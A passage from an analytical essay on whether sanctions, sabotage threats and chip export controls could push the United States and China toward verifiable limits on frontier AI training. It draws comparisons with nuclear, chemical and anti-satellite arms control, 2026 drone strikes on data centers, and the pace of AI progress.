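Vaynman and Volpe call the last row of the table a "dead zone" for arms control. It has only five episodes, and not all are informative. For instance, it's hard to see what two governments would have gained from a treaty on motor vehicles, and the recent drones in the table have existed only since 2006. The strongest evidence comes from technologies that changed rows, because comparing the same technology at two dates leaves fewer other differences that could explain the result.

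Even these comparisons can be ambiguous. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missile launchers in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe stress that by then military missiles had moved into hardened silos, while civilian space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations are compatible, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show how much each development mattered.

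The chemical case also shows that wide civilian use doesn't rule out an agreement. Industries throughout the economy use chemicals, but Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as narrow because chemical weapons had a small role in most armed forces. States signed a ban with inspections in 1993, after industry pressed for rules to protect its trade secrets. An agreement on AI is harder because armed forces use AI widely too.

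### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology moved from the easiest row of the table to the hardest within about a decade. In the 1960s, satellites had only a few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States relied on its own intelligence to check Soviet compliance.

During the 1970s, military and civilian spacecraft became more alike. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began selling satellite services to shippers and surveyors. An inspector searching a satellite for hidden weapons could now learn a great deal about these military and commercial uses.

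The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered the shuttle a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to offer the Soviets any way to verify its purpose. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites could hide weapons. Further attempts to agree on a ban failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections could expose sensitive military and civilian information.

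Poor relations between the superpowers could also explain the failure of the satellite talks. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first round had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the two governments signed a missile agreement in June of that year. The governments also agreed on missile inspections in 1987, while the last round of satellite talks was making no progress. This is good evidence that the technology mattered, since the governments and the period were the same. But their interests in the two agreements differed. The Reagan administration wanted space-based missile defenses, which a broad ban could have restricted, so it had another reason to conclude that the verification problem could not be solved.

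The data don't record whether anyone made threats, so they can't show whether pressure would have made these talks succeed. The nearest evidence comes from defeated countries. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. One company made artillery while claiming to do railway work, and the inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war. Iraq also admitted weapons inspectors after its defeat in 1991. Force can open mixed civilian and military industry to inspectors, but in these cases it took a military victory, which neither the United States nor China can expect to win over the other without intolerable losses.

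### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and governments to refuse access to code on which many other systems depend. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, make it cheaper to repurpose civilian AI for war. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, official American and Chinese statements of July 2025 both overlooked this general-purpose character.

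In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe extend their judgment to AGI. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because its inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They also expect AI to let armed forces convert some civilian systems to military use within hours instead of months.

But AI isn't among the 24 technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, and the dataset's rules probably exclude it. They include only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They leave out components, means of production, and technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a technology of that last kind. Their appendix scores a few of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. All three are widely used, their military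 uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and no arms agreement limits them.

Vaynman and Volpe chose not to count these as further support for their theory. States have little to gain from mutual limits on something like electricity, so the lack of a treaty isn't evidence that inspections were the obstacle. The choice is sensible, but it means their forecast for AI is based on the theory, not on a record of comparable technologies. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, states would also have far more to gain from limiting it than from limiting electricity.

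The result also depends on how the technology is defined. For the nuclear case, Vaynman and Volpe looked at the capacity to produce bomb material rather than everything that uses nuclear physics. We could define the AI case just as narrowly, as the training of the largest models. Only a few organizations can afford that, and they need large data centers. By the paper's criteria of cost and range of use, frontier training looks much more like uranium enrichment than AI as a whole does.

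AI inspections differ from nuclear inspections mainly in what inspectors would learn. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology plants, where a single fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might need to know how many chips the operators have, how they connect them, and how heavily they use them. Those facts could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, whereas an enrichment plant contains few secrets of that kind.

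Unlike the other cases in the dead zone, a limit on training doesn't require inspectors to tell military work from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, but everyone would have had to give up trucks and tractors. Daley's imagined agreement likewise covers any training run above a set amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Civilians would lose little if developers only had to declare such runs, as Daley proposes. If the agreement banned the runs, a country would lose whatever the models would have contributed to its economy. That loss would be an obstacle to a limit even if inspectors could check compliance easily.

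My own placement would be closer to nuclear technology than Vaynman and Volpe's, but still some distance from it.

A threat of sabotage could also widen that distance. A government that fears sabotage of its largest training sites might spread the training across ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors would find it harder to recognize and would see more of the unrelated work done there.

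### A line that governments drew

These comparisons can make the nuclear side look simpler than it was. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where that line was. Governments took more than a decade after 1945 to found the agency, and they adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available.

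The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran fits this account. Negotiators chose the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment because both sides could accept it, not because physics separates peaceful from military use at that level. They could agree on a number because inspectors had a way to measure enrichment. For AI, the closest equivalent is the amount of computation in a training run, but better algorithms can change what a given amount produces.

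Vaynman and Volpe agree that political choices can make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. The superpowers put their missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which incidentally made them easier to tell from space rockets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to create a similar distinction deliberately. Its members would give military AI recognizable features, such as digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and would withhold technology from countries that refused to do the same.

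Those who propose such a cartel say it could work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals. Supporters of MAIM fear that it would. The cartel would also do little about a company that trains a superintelligent model for civilian customers, because it would mark military systems and leave civilian development alone. It could still make agreements on particular AI weapons easier to reach.

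### When companies own the technology

When private companies own AI, the party harmed by an attack may not be the one that can meet the attacker's demands. A rival that sabotaged an American data center would damage a company's property but make its demands to the US government. Daley notes that governments would sign an AI agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets and incentives.

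Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the American government has much influence over AI companies. They could resist expensive protection against sabotage if they saw no need for it. Washington would find it just as hard to keep the whole industry vulnerable to reassure China, because several companies own it and many of its parts have backups. Mueller adds that companies have strong reasons to advertise how powerful AGI will be, since this attracts investment, and that the government can do relatively little to correct them. A rival's fear, and hence its willingness to attack, may therefore depend partly on what companies tell their investors.

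Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites owned by civilian companies with no role in national security, particularly in a country with a free press, because there is less left to reveal. The 2015 Iran agreement follows this pattern, with extensive monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. AI companies fit the pattern less well when they also work for armed forces or intelligence agencies.

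Sanctions already act largely through companies. Financial sanctions hurt Iran because foreign banks stopped dealing with it to protect their access to the American financial system. When governments lifted many of the sanctions in January 2016, large European banks still stayed away because they worried about the remaining American rules. Secretary of State John Kerry met bankers in London that May to reassure them. Private banks thus decided how much Iran received of the benefit the American government had promised. An offer of chips or cloud services in return for limits on AI could have the same weakness.

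A government can also protect companies from the effects of sanctions. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) found that Russian companies that came under Western sanctions after 2014 lost business compared with similar companies, but that the Russian government shielded those it considered strategic. A government racing for superintelligence would surely consider its leading AI laboratories strategic. Sanctions on them might then cost the government money without giving the laboratories much reason to ask it to make an agreement.

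Economic pressure on companies helped one arms agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets, so they had good reason to support membership even if they would have preferred no treaty. The pressure came with an unusually clear assurance that the rules applied to every country and that a country could escape the restrictions by joining.

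Still, few chemical companies wanted to sell nerve gas, so the ban itself cost them almost nothing. A cap on frontier training would restrict the main product of the companies whose support it would need. The chemical industry is therefore a poor guide to how hard AI companies would fight a limit, although its example suggests that AI companies would rather help write the rules than lose access to large markets.

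The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules for nuclear sales, is a closer parallel to AI in this respect because it restricted a product that companies wanted to sell. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize its commercial origins. Exporters wanted fair competition, and common rules kept careful sellers from losing contracts to careless ones. AI companies have a similar reason to prefer a limit that also binds their competitors. But the exporters could keep selling to approved customers, whereas a cap on training would apply to everyone.

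AI companies have written rules for stopping their own work. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out further development of any model whose risks remained critical even with safeguards.

Neither company was responding to a foreign threat, and each can rewrite its own policy. The policies show that these laboratories accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to stop. They don't show that a laboratory would stop under coercion, or that its competitors would stop too. Shaw and colleagues describe the laboratories as powerful actors whose decisions about releasing models can directly affect risk, but no laboratory can make promises for the United States.

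The US government can credibly promise China that American companies will stay below a training cap only if it has the power to enforce the cap. Suppose Congress passed a law that let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who had only this law to rely on couldn't credibly make that promise, because an international cap would have to apply much earlier to keep developers well away from that point.

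China's government can intervene in companies more directly. In November 2020, it halted the stock market debut of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It could probably order its AI laboratories to stop, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether they had complied. Foreigners can learn a lot about American companies, but the US government has less power to commit them.

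If the US government responded to threats of sabotage by moving the leading AI laboratories into guarded military sites, it would gain more power to halt their work. But inspectors checking an agreement would then have to enter places full of other military secrets, where Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be hardest to reach.

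## Chips and data centers as targets of pressure

A frontier AI project needs many advanced chips, whether a company or an army runs it, and a rival can refuse to sell those chips, bomb them or ask to count them. People who want to control AI through its hardware often compare compute with fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. If the comparison holds, findings about nuclear pressure might apply to AI despite the differences in civilian use and ownership. It works fairly well until a developer finishes training a model, and badly after that.

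### Chips, centrifuges and uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the input to AI that a government could most easily control. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and a handful of companies dominate their production. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy, and nobody has a good way to measure talent. The paper likens training a model to enriching uranium, because both are long, expensive processes that depend on something hard to make.

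The match with nuclear technology isn't exact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge because it does the processing, a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant, and data corresponds to uranium. A government can try to stop a bomb program by withholding either uranium or centrifuges, but for AI it can withhold only the chips.

| | Fissile material | Compute |
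|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Radioactivity gives it away at close range, but states can bury enrichment plants | Large data centers are hard to hide, but chips in transit look like other electronics |
| Suppliers | Between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment under export control | A single company for some steps |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | Roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days for a very large training run |
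| Replacement | Stocks last indefinitely, and nothing else will do | Chips become outdated in a few years, and weaker ones can partly substitute |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | One trained model yields any number of copies |

Advanced AI chips have few suppliers, which makes them easier to control. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It used machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and the American company Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, a type of chip widely used to train AI. Nuclear exporters never controlled their market so tightly. But because the United States and its partners hold this control over chips, it is more useful for sanctions than for mutual limits. Their control may also weaken, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that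 a Chinese team had built a prototype of ASML's machine, although it had not yet produced working chips.

The amounts are harder to compare. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the quantity from which a state might make a bomb. For AI there is no such quantity, but 10²⁶ operations has been a common mark for a very large training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice. The run then takes

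10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for 100 days. By a similar rough calculation, Iran would have needed about 6,000 of its first-generation centrifuges for a year to produce one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Both jobs take thousands of machines in a large building, so spies have something to look for. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centers as large as the ones that train frontier models, by an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite.

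An embargo on new chips should hurt the target more each year, unless the target learns to make its own, because the chips it already has soon fall behind the newest ones. A stockpile of enriched uranium, by contrast, keeps its value however long an embargo lasts. Better algorithms reduce the harm from a chip embargo by letting developers get the same capability from less compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that hardware controls may mostly affect when a rival gets a capability, rather than whether it does.

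The comparison between chips and fissile material fails once a model exists. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because each bomb needs its own fissile material. A trained model is a list of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. If each number takes up one byte, a model with a trillion of them fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after a company publishes them, still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

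An AI agreement could undo less than a nuclear agreement can. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear deal, and inspectors could measure what was left. A government that promised to give up a dangerous model couldn't prove that it had kept no copy. It could only give up the chips or the right to train a successor. So coercion probably has to succeed before training is finished if it is to lead to limits that inspectors can check.

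### Seeing how close a rival is

A threat to act when a rival reaches some threshold is useful only if the threatening state can tell when the rival is approaching it. Days after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior American officials didn't believe the result until they saw more evidence. The essay argues that superintelligence would be unlikely to leave a trace as clear as those samples. People might take some time to agree that a system was superintelligent.

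The nuclear precedent offers limited reassurance, because the samples came from a bomb that had already exploded. Three weeks after the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A state that wants to sabotage a project before it succeeds needs earlier warning than the United States had in 1949. The inspections in Iran after 2015 are a better comparison, because they let outsiders estimate how many months Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a weapon. However, nobody knows how many months of work separate a given AI model from superintelligence.

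Outsiders who don't know what a model can do usually try to estimate how much computation went into training it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this method in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

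President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. An agreement with that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A lower one would catch more of them, but also more projects that nobody is worried about. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a rival's total stock of chips may be a better guide to its progress than the size of any one training run.

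Poor observation also weakens the threat. Suppose a rival crosses a forbidden line in 5% of years. Intelligence agencies notice 80% of these crossings, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be false. A state that acted on every alarm would usually be sabotaging a rival that had complied, which would give the rival less reason to comply. If false alarms occurred in only 0.1% of the years without a crossing, as they might with something as distinctive as radioactive debris, about 2% of alarms would be false.

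### Export controls since 2022

American controls on chip exports to China are the longest-running attempt to pressure a rival's AI industry. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said they worried about military uses, including weapons design. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

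At least at first, the US chip controls on China were not quite coercion, because Washington did not tell Beijing what it could do to get them lifted or ask it to accept limits on AI. Nonproliferation sanctions usually come with a demand. The chip controls were closer to the Western technology embargo on the Soviet bloc, and they are better evidence about slowing a rival than about bargaining with one.

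US export rules for AI chips have changed almost every year. The first version applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 of them to train the model behind its success in January 2025. The Commerce Department had extended the rule to those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia had responded with a weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the rules to the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to license the much stronger H200.

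On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also reach data centers outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They closed a gap that has no real nuclear equivalent, because enriched uranium, unlike computing power, can't be rented and used remotely.

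Smugglers have moved many chips past the controls, but nobody knows how many. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) puts the number that reached China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed smuggling was happening (PBS News).

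The estimate's wide range matters for arms control. At the low end, the smuggled chips would be too few for the training run calculated above, but at the middle they would be enough for almost five such runs at once, if a single developer had them all. Chips are easy to count in principle, as Sastry and colleagues argue, but they have no tracking system like the one for uranium. Governments know where most uranium is because treaties oblige states to keep records and admit inspectors who check them.

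China has responded with its own export controls. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would require licenses, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States a day after the American rule on memory. Its most effective measure was restricting rare earths, a group of metals essential for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. It did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, not chip controls, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Supplies fell in the United States and elsewhere, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore them to levels it considered appropriate.

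One exchange does look like coercion between equals. On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended many of its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and at the end of October he and President Xi agreed to suspend both sets of new rules for a year.

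Both governments used pressure in this episode, and each got the other to ease its restrictions. In that respect, the episode is better evidence about a rivalry between two strong states than most of the sanctions record. But neither government accepted a limit on its own AI, and as far as is publicly known, neither asked the other to accept one.

It's also unclear how much leverage the chip controls still give Washington. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license, but that there had been few orders because China was trying to build up its own industry. If Beijing prefers to do without American chips, offering to sell it more won't win many concessions. It may instead be refusing the H200 in the hope of getting a better chip. Sastry and colleagues had warned that the controls would encourage a supply chain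 without American parts, so each year of pressure may leave the United States with less to offer.

### What the gap between models can show

Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. China's AI models are only months behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October 2026, shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months at hacking.

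The three-month gap doesn't by itself show whether the controls have failed or have kept China from drawing level, because we don't know how large it would have been without them. The controls set China back three months if there would otherwise have been no gap, and they had no effect if it would have been three months anyway. They might even have narrowed the gap, say from five months, if scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods that they would otherwise have neglected.

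A small gap between American and Chinese models is also consistent with a severe shortage of chips in China. If algorithms account for most recent progress, as Kaplan says, and if they spread easily, then a country with far less compute could stay close behind the leader. It can also train on the output of the leader's models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025. The shortage might instead limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve or how many experiments they can run, which a comparison of each country's best model would not show.

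The published comparisons include only models that outsiders can use, and laboratories usually have stronger ones in testing. Raschka compared downloadable models with closed ones, so the estimate leaves out any closed Chinese model that may be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American models improved twice as fast, the same three-month lag would also represent twice the difference in ability.

Evidence from inside the companies is more useful, though there isn't much of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This suggests the controls were slowing at least one developer, and Liang had little reason to flatter American policy. Comparing Chinese laboratories that lost access to chips with similar ones that had stockpiled them would be better still, but it would measure only how much the controls slowed China. Slowing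 a rival doesn't necessarily make it readier to sign an agreement, since it may refuse to accept limits until it has caught up.

### Drones over data centers

Attackers targeted data centers twice in 2026. In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

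Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its three zones in the Emirates. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had still resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine. A data center at Sasovo shut down overnight on October 7, drones damaged another in the Kaluga region on October 9, and a third in Vladimir suspended operations on October 11, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The company had only six data centers, as Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around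 cities.

Many of Yandex's services were returning by October 12. Industry sources told a Russian newspaper that replacing the damaged machines could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex eventually restored access to about 97% of the data in its cloud but could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform.

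These attacks are good evidence that data centers are vulnerable. Data centers are large and can't move, and drones reached three of Yandex's within five days. This raises p in the earlier inequality, the chance that sabotage succeeds, at least for an attacker willing to strike openly. But a developer that regularly saves copies of a half-trained model in several places could resume training wherever it had enough spare chips. An attack on the hardware would then delay the project by weeks or months rather than end it.

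Export controls can make that delay longer. Yandex's three supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, which Martin expects Russia to have trouble replacing because they are American designs. The same drones would do less lasting harm to a company that could order new chips. Studies that treat sanctions and strikes as separate tools would miss this interaction. Because of export controls, sabotage might also delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, unless China can make enough chips of its own.

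The attacks are almost no evidence about whether threats make states hold back on AI, because nobody demanded that Amazon, Yandex or their governments limit what they trained. Kyiv called its strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and Iran was at war. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed, but that threat was meant to deter war rather than AI development. Russia was also an unlikely target for a demand about superintelligence. Martin cites a Russian university's estimate that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

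Russia is a nuclear power and did not respond to the Yandex strikes with nuclear weapons. This is at most weak evidence for MAIM, because Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than four years and Ukraine had already hit airfields, refineries and other targets inside Russia. An American strike on a Chinese data center in peacetime would start a new conflict.

How owners react to strikes on data centers may matter more for arms control than the damage. The Emirates began to consider putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Yandex changed its default backup settings and that the strikes prompted some Russian customers to move to foreign clouds. These precautions are sensible, but underground sites and scattered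 copies are harder for outsiders to monitor. Iraq similarly moved its weapons work to secret sites after its Osirak reactor was bombed. If governments respond to threats against AI by burying their data centers, outsiders will have more trouble finding compute, which will weaken one of the best reasons for comparing it with fissile material.

### Talks while the controls stayed in force

The United States and China have kept talking about AI while restricting each other's trade. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments went further during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

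The two governments' announcements matched closely, except that the American side used President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Berkowitz observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

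On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, and that they would keep competing, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

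The new chip restrictions followed on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead and was friendly, although Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Afterward, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in decisions about major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is still a principle about how armed forces use AI, and Bessent mentioned no way for either country to check that the other was following it.

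This sequence counts against the claim that pressure makes talks impossible. Washington tightened its controls days before a summit, and Beijing neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI. But analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the relationship. China also had little time to react before the leaders met, so its response over the following months will be more informative.

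It is much harder to say that the pressure helped. The United States had eased some of its pressure before September. The administration had agreed to license the H200 the previous December, and the two countries were observing a trade truce that the leaders extended by two months during Xi's visit. Depending on their view of pressure, observers could credit the dialogue to four years of controls or to the easing. Both governments also had other reasons to talk. AI had become more capable and more worrying, and each wanted the other's cooperation on tariffs, rare earths and Iran.

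The country applying most of the pressure on AI was also the less willing to accept limits in the talks, whereas the usual expectation is that pressure brings a reluctant rival to negotiate. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The United States may be less willing because it is ahead. The leader loses more from rules that slow everyone, and chip controls that protect its lead could make it even less interested in such rules.

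The two governments also gave up little by agreeing to an incident channel, which helps both sides and requires no inspectors and no halt to any project. Rivals often accept such measures even when they are far from accepting limits on weapons, so the channel isn't strong evidence that limits will follow. A more revealing test would be an American offer to license better chips in return for a verified cap on training that also bound American companies. Beijing's answer would show how much it still wants the chips, and the debate in Washington over whether to make the offer would show how much the United States wants a cap.

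## The speed of AI progress

When coercion led to nuclear limits, it usually took years. If AI shifts power within months, sanctions may come too late. A fast shift can also create what political scientists call a commitment problem, which stops two states from reaching a bargain that both would prefer to a fight.

### How long pressure and talks have taken

The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* put the average sanctions episode at about three years when it succeeded and eight when it failed. The fastest nuclear weapons programs held their first test about four years after the decision to build a weapon.

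METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete in about half of its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. It found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The table shows how many of these doublings would fit into some well-known episodes.

| Episode | Time taken | Doublings at seven months each |
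|---|---|---|
| American bomb, from Roosevelt's approval to the first test (1941–45) | 3 years 9 months | 6 |
| Soviet bomb, from Stalin's crash program to the first test (1945–49) | 4 years | 7 |
| Chinese bomb, from the decision to the first test (1955–64) | 9 years 9 months | 17 |
| UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program (2006–16) | 9 years 1 month | 16 |
| SALT I, the first superpower talks on limiting long-range nuclear forces (1969–72) | 2 years 6 months | 4 |
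| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1981–87) | 6 years | 10 |
| Iran nuclear deal, from the interim to the final agreement (2013–15) | 1 year 8 months | 3 |

At that rate, a model that could handle one-hour tasks when the SALT I talks opened would have handled 20-hour tasks by the time the leaders signed the agreements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would have raised the task length to about 180 hours.

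These lengths depend on when one starts counting. European governments began nuclear talks with Iran in 2003, so one could equally say the deal took twelve years. Governments can also move faster when they are frightened. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the 1963 test ban in under two weeks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But they had been discussing a ban on and off since 1958, and they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement reached in a hurry would probably also leave out whatever was hardest to inspect.

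### How fast AI is moving

AI may now be speeding up its own development. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

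This evidence led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

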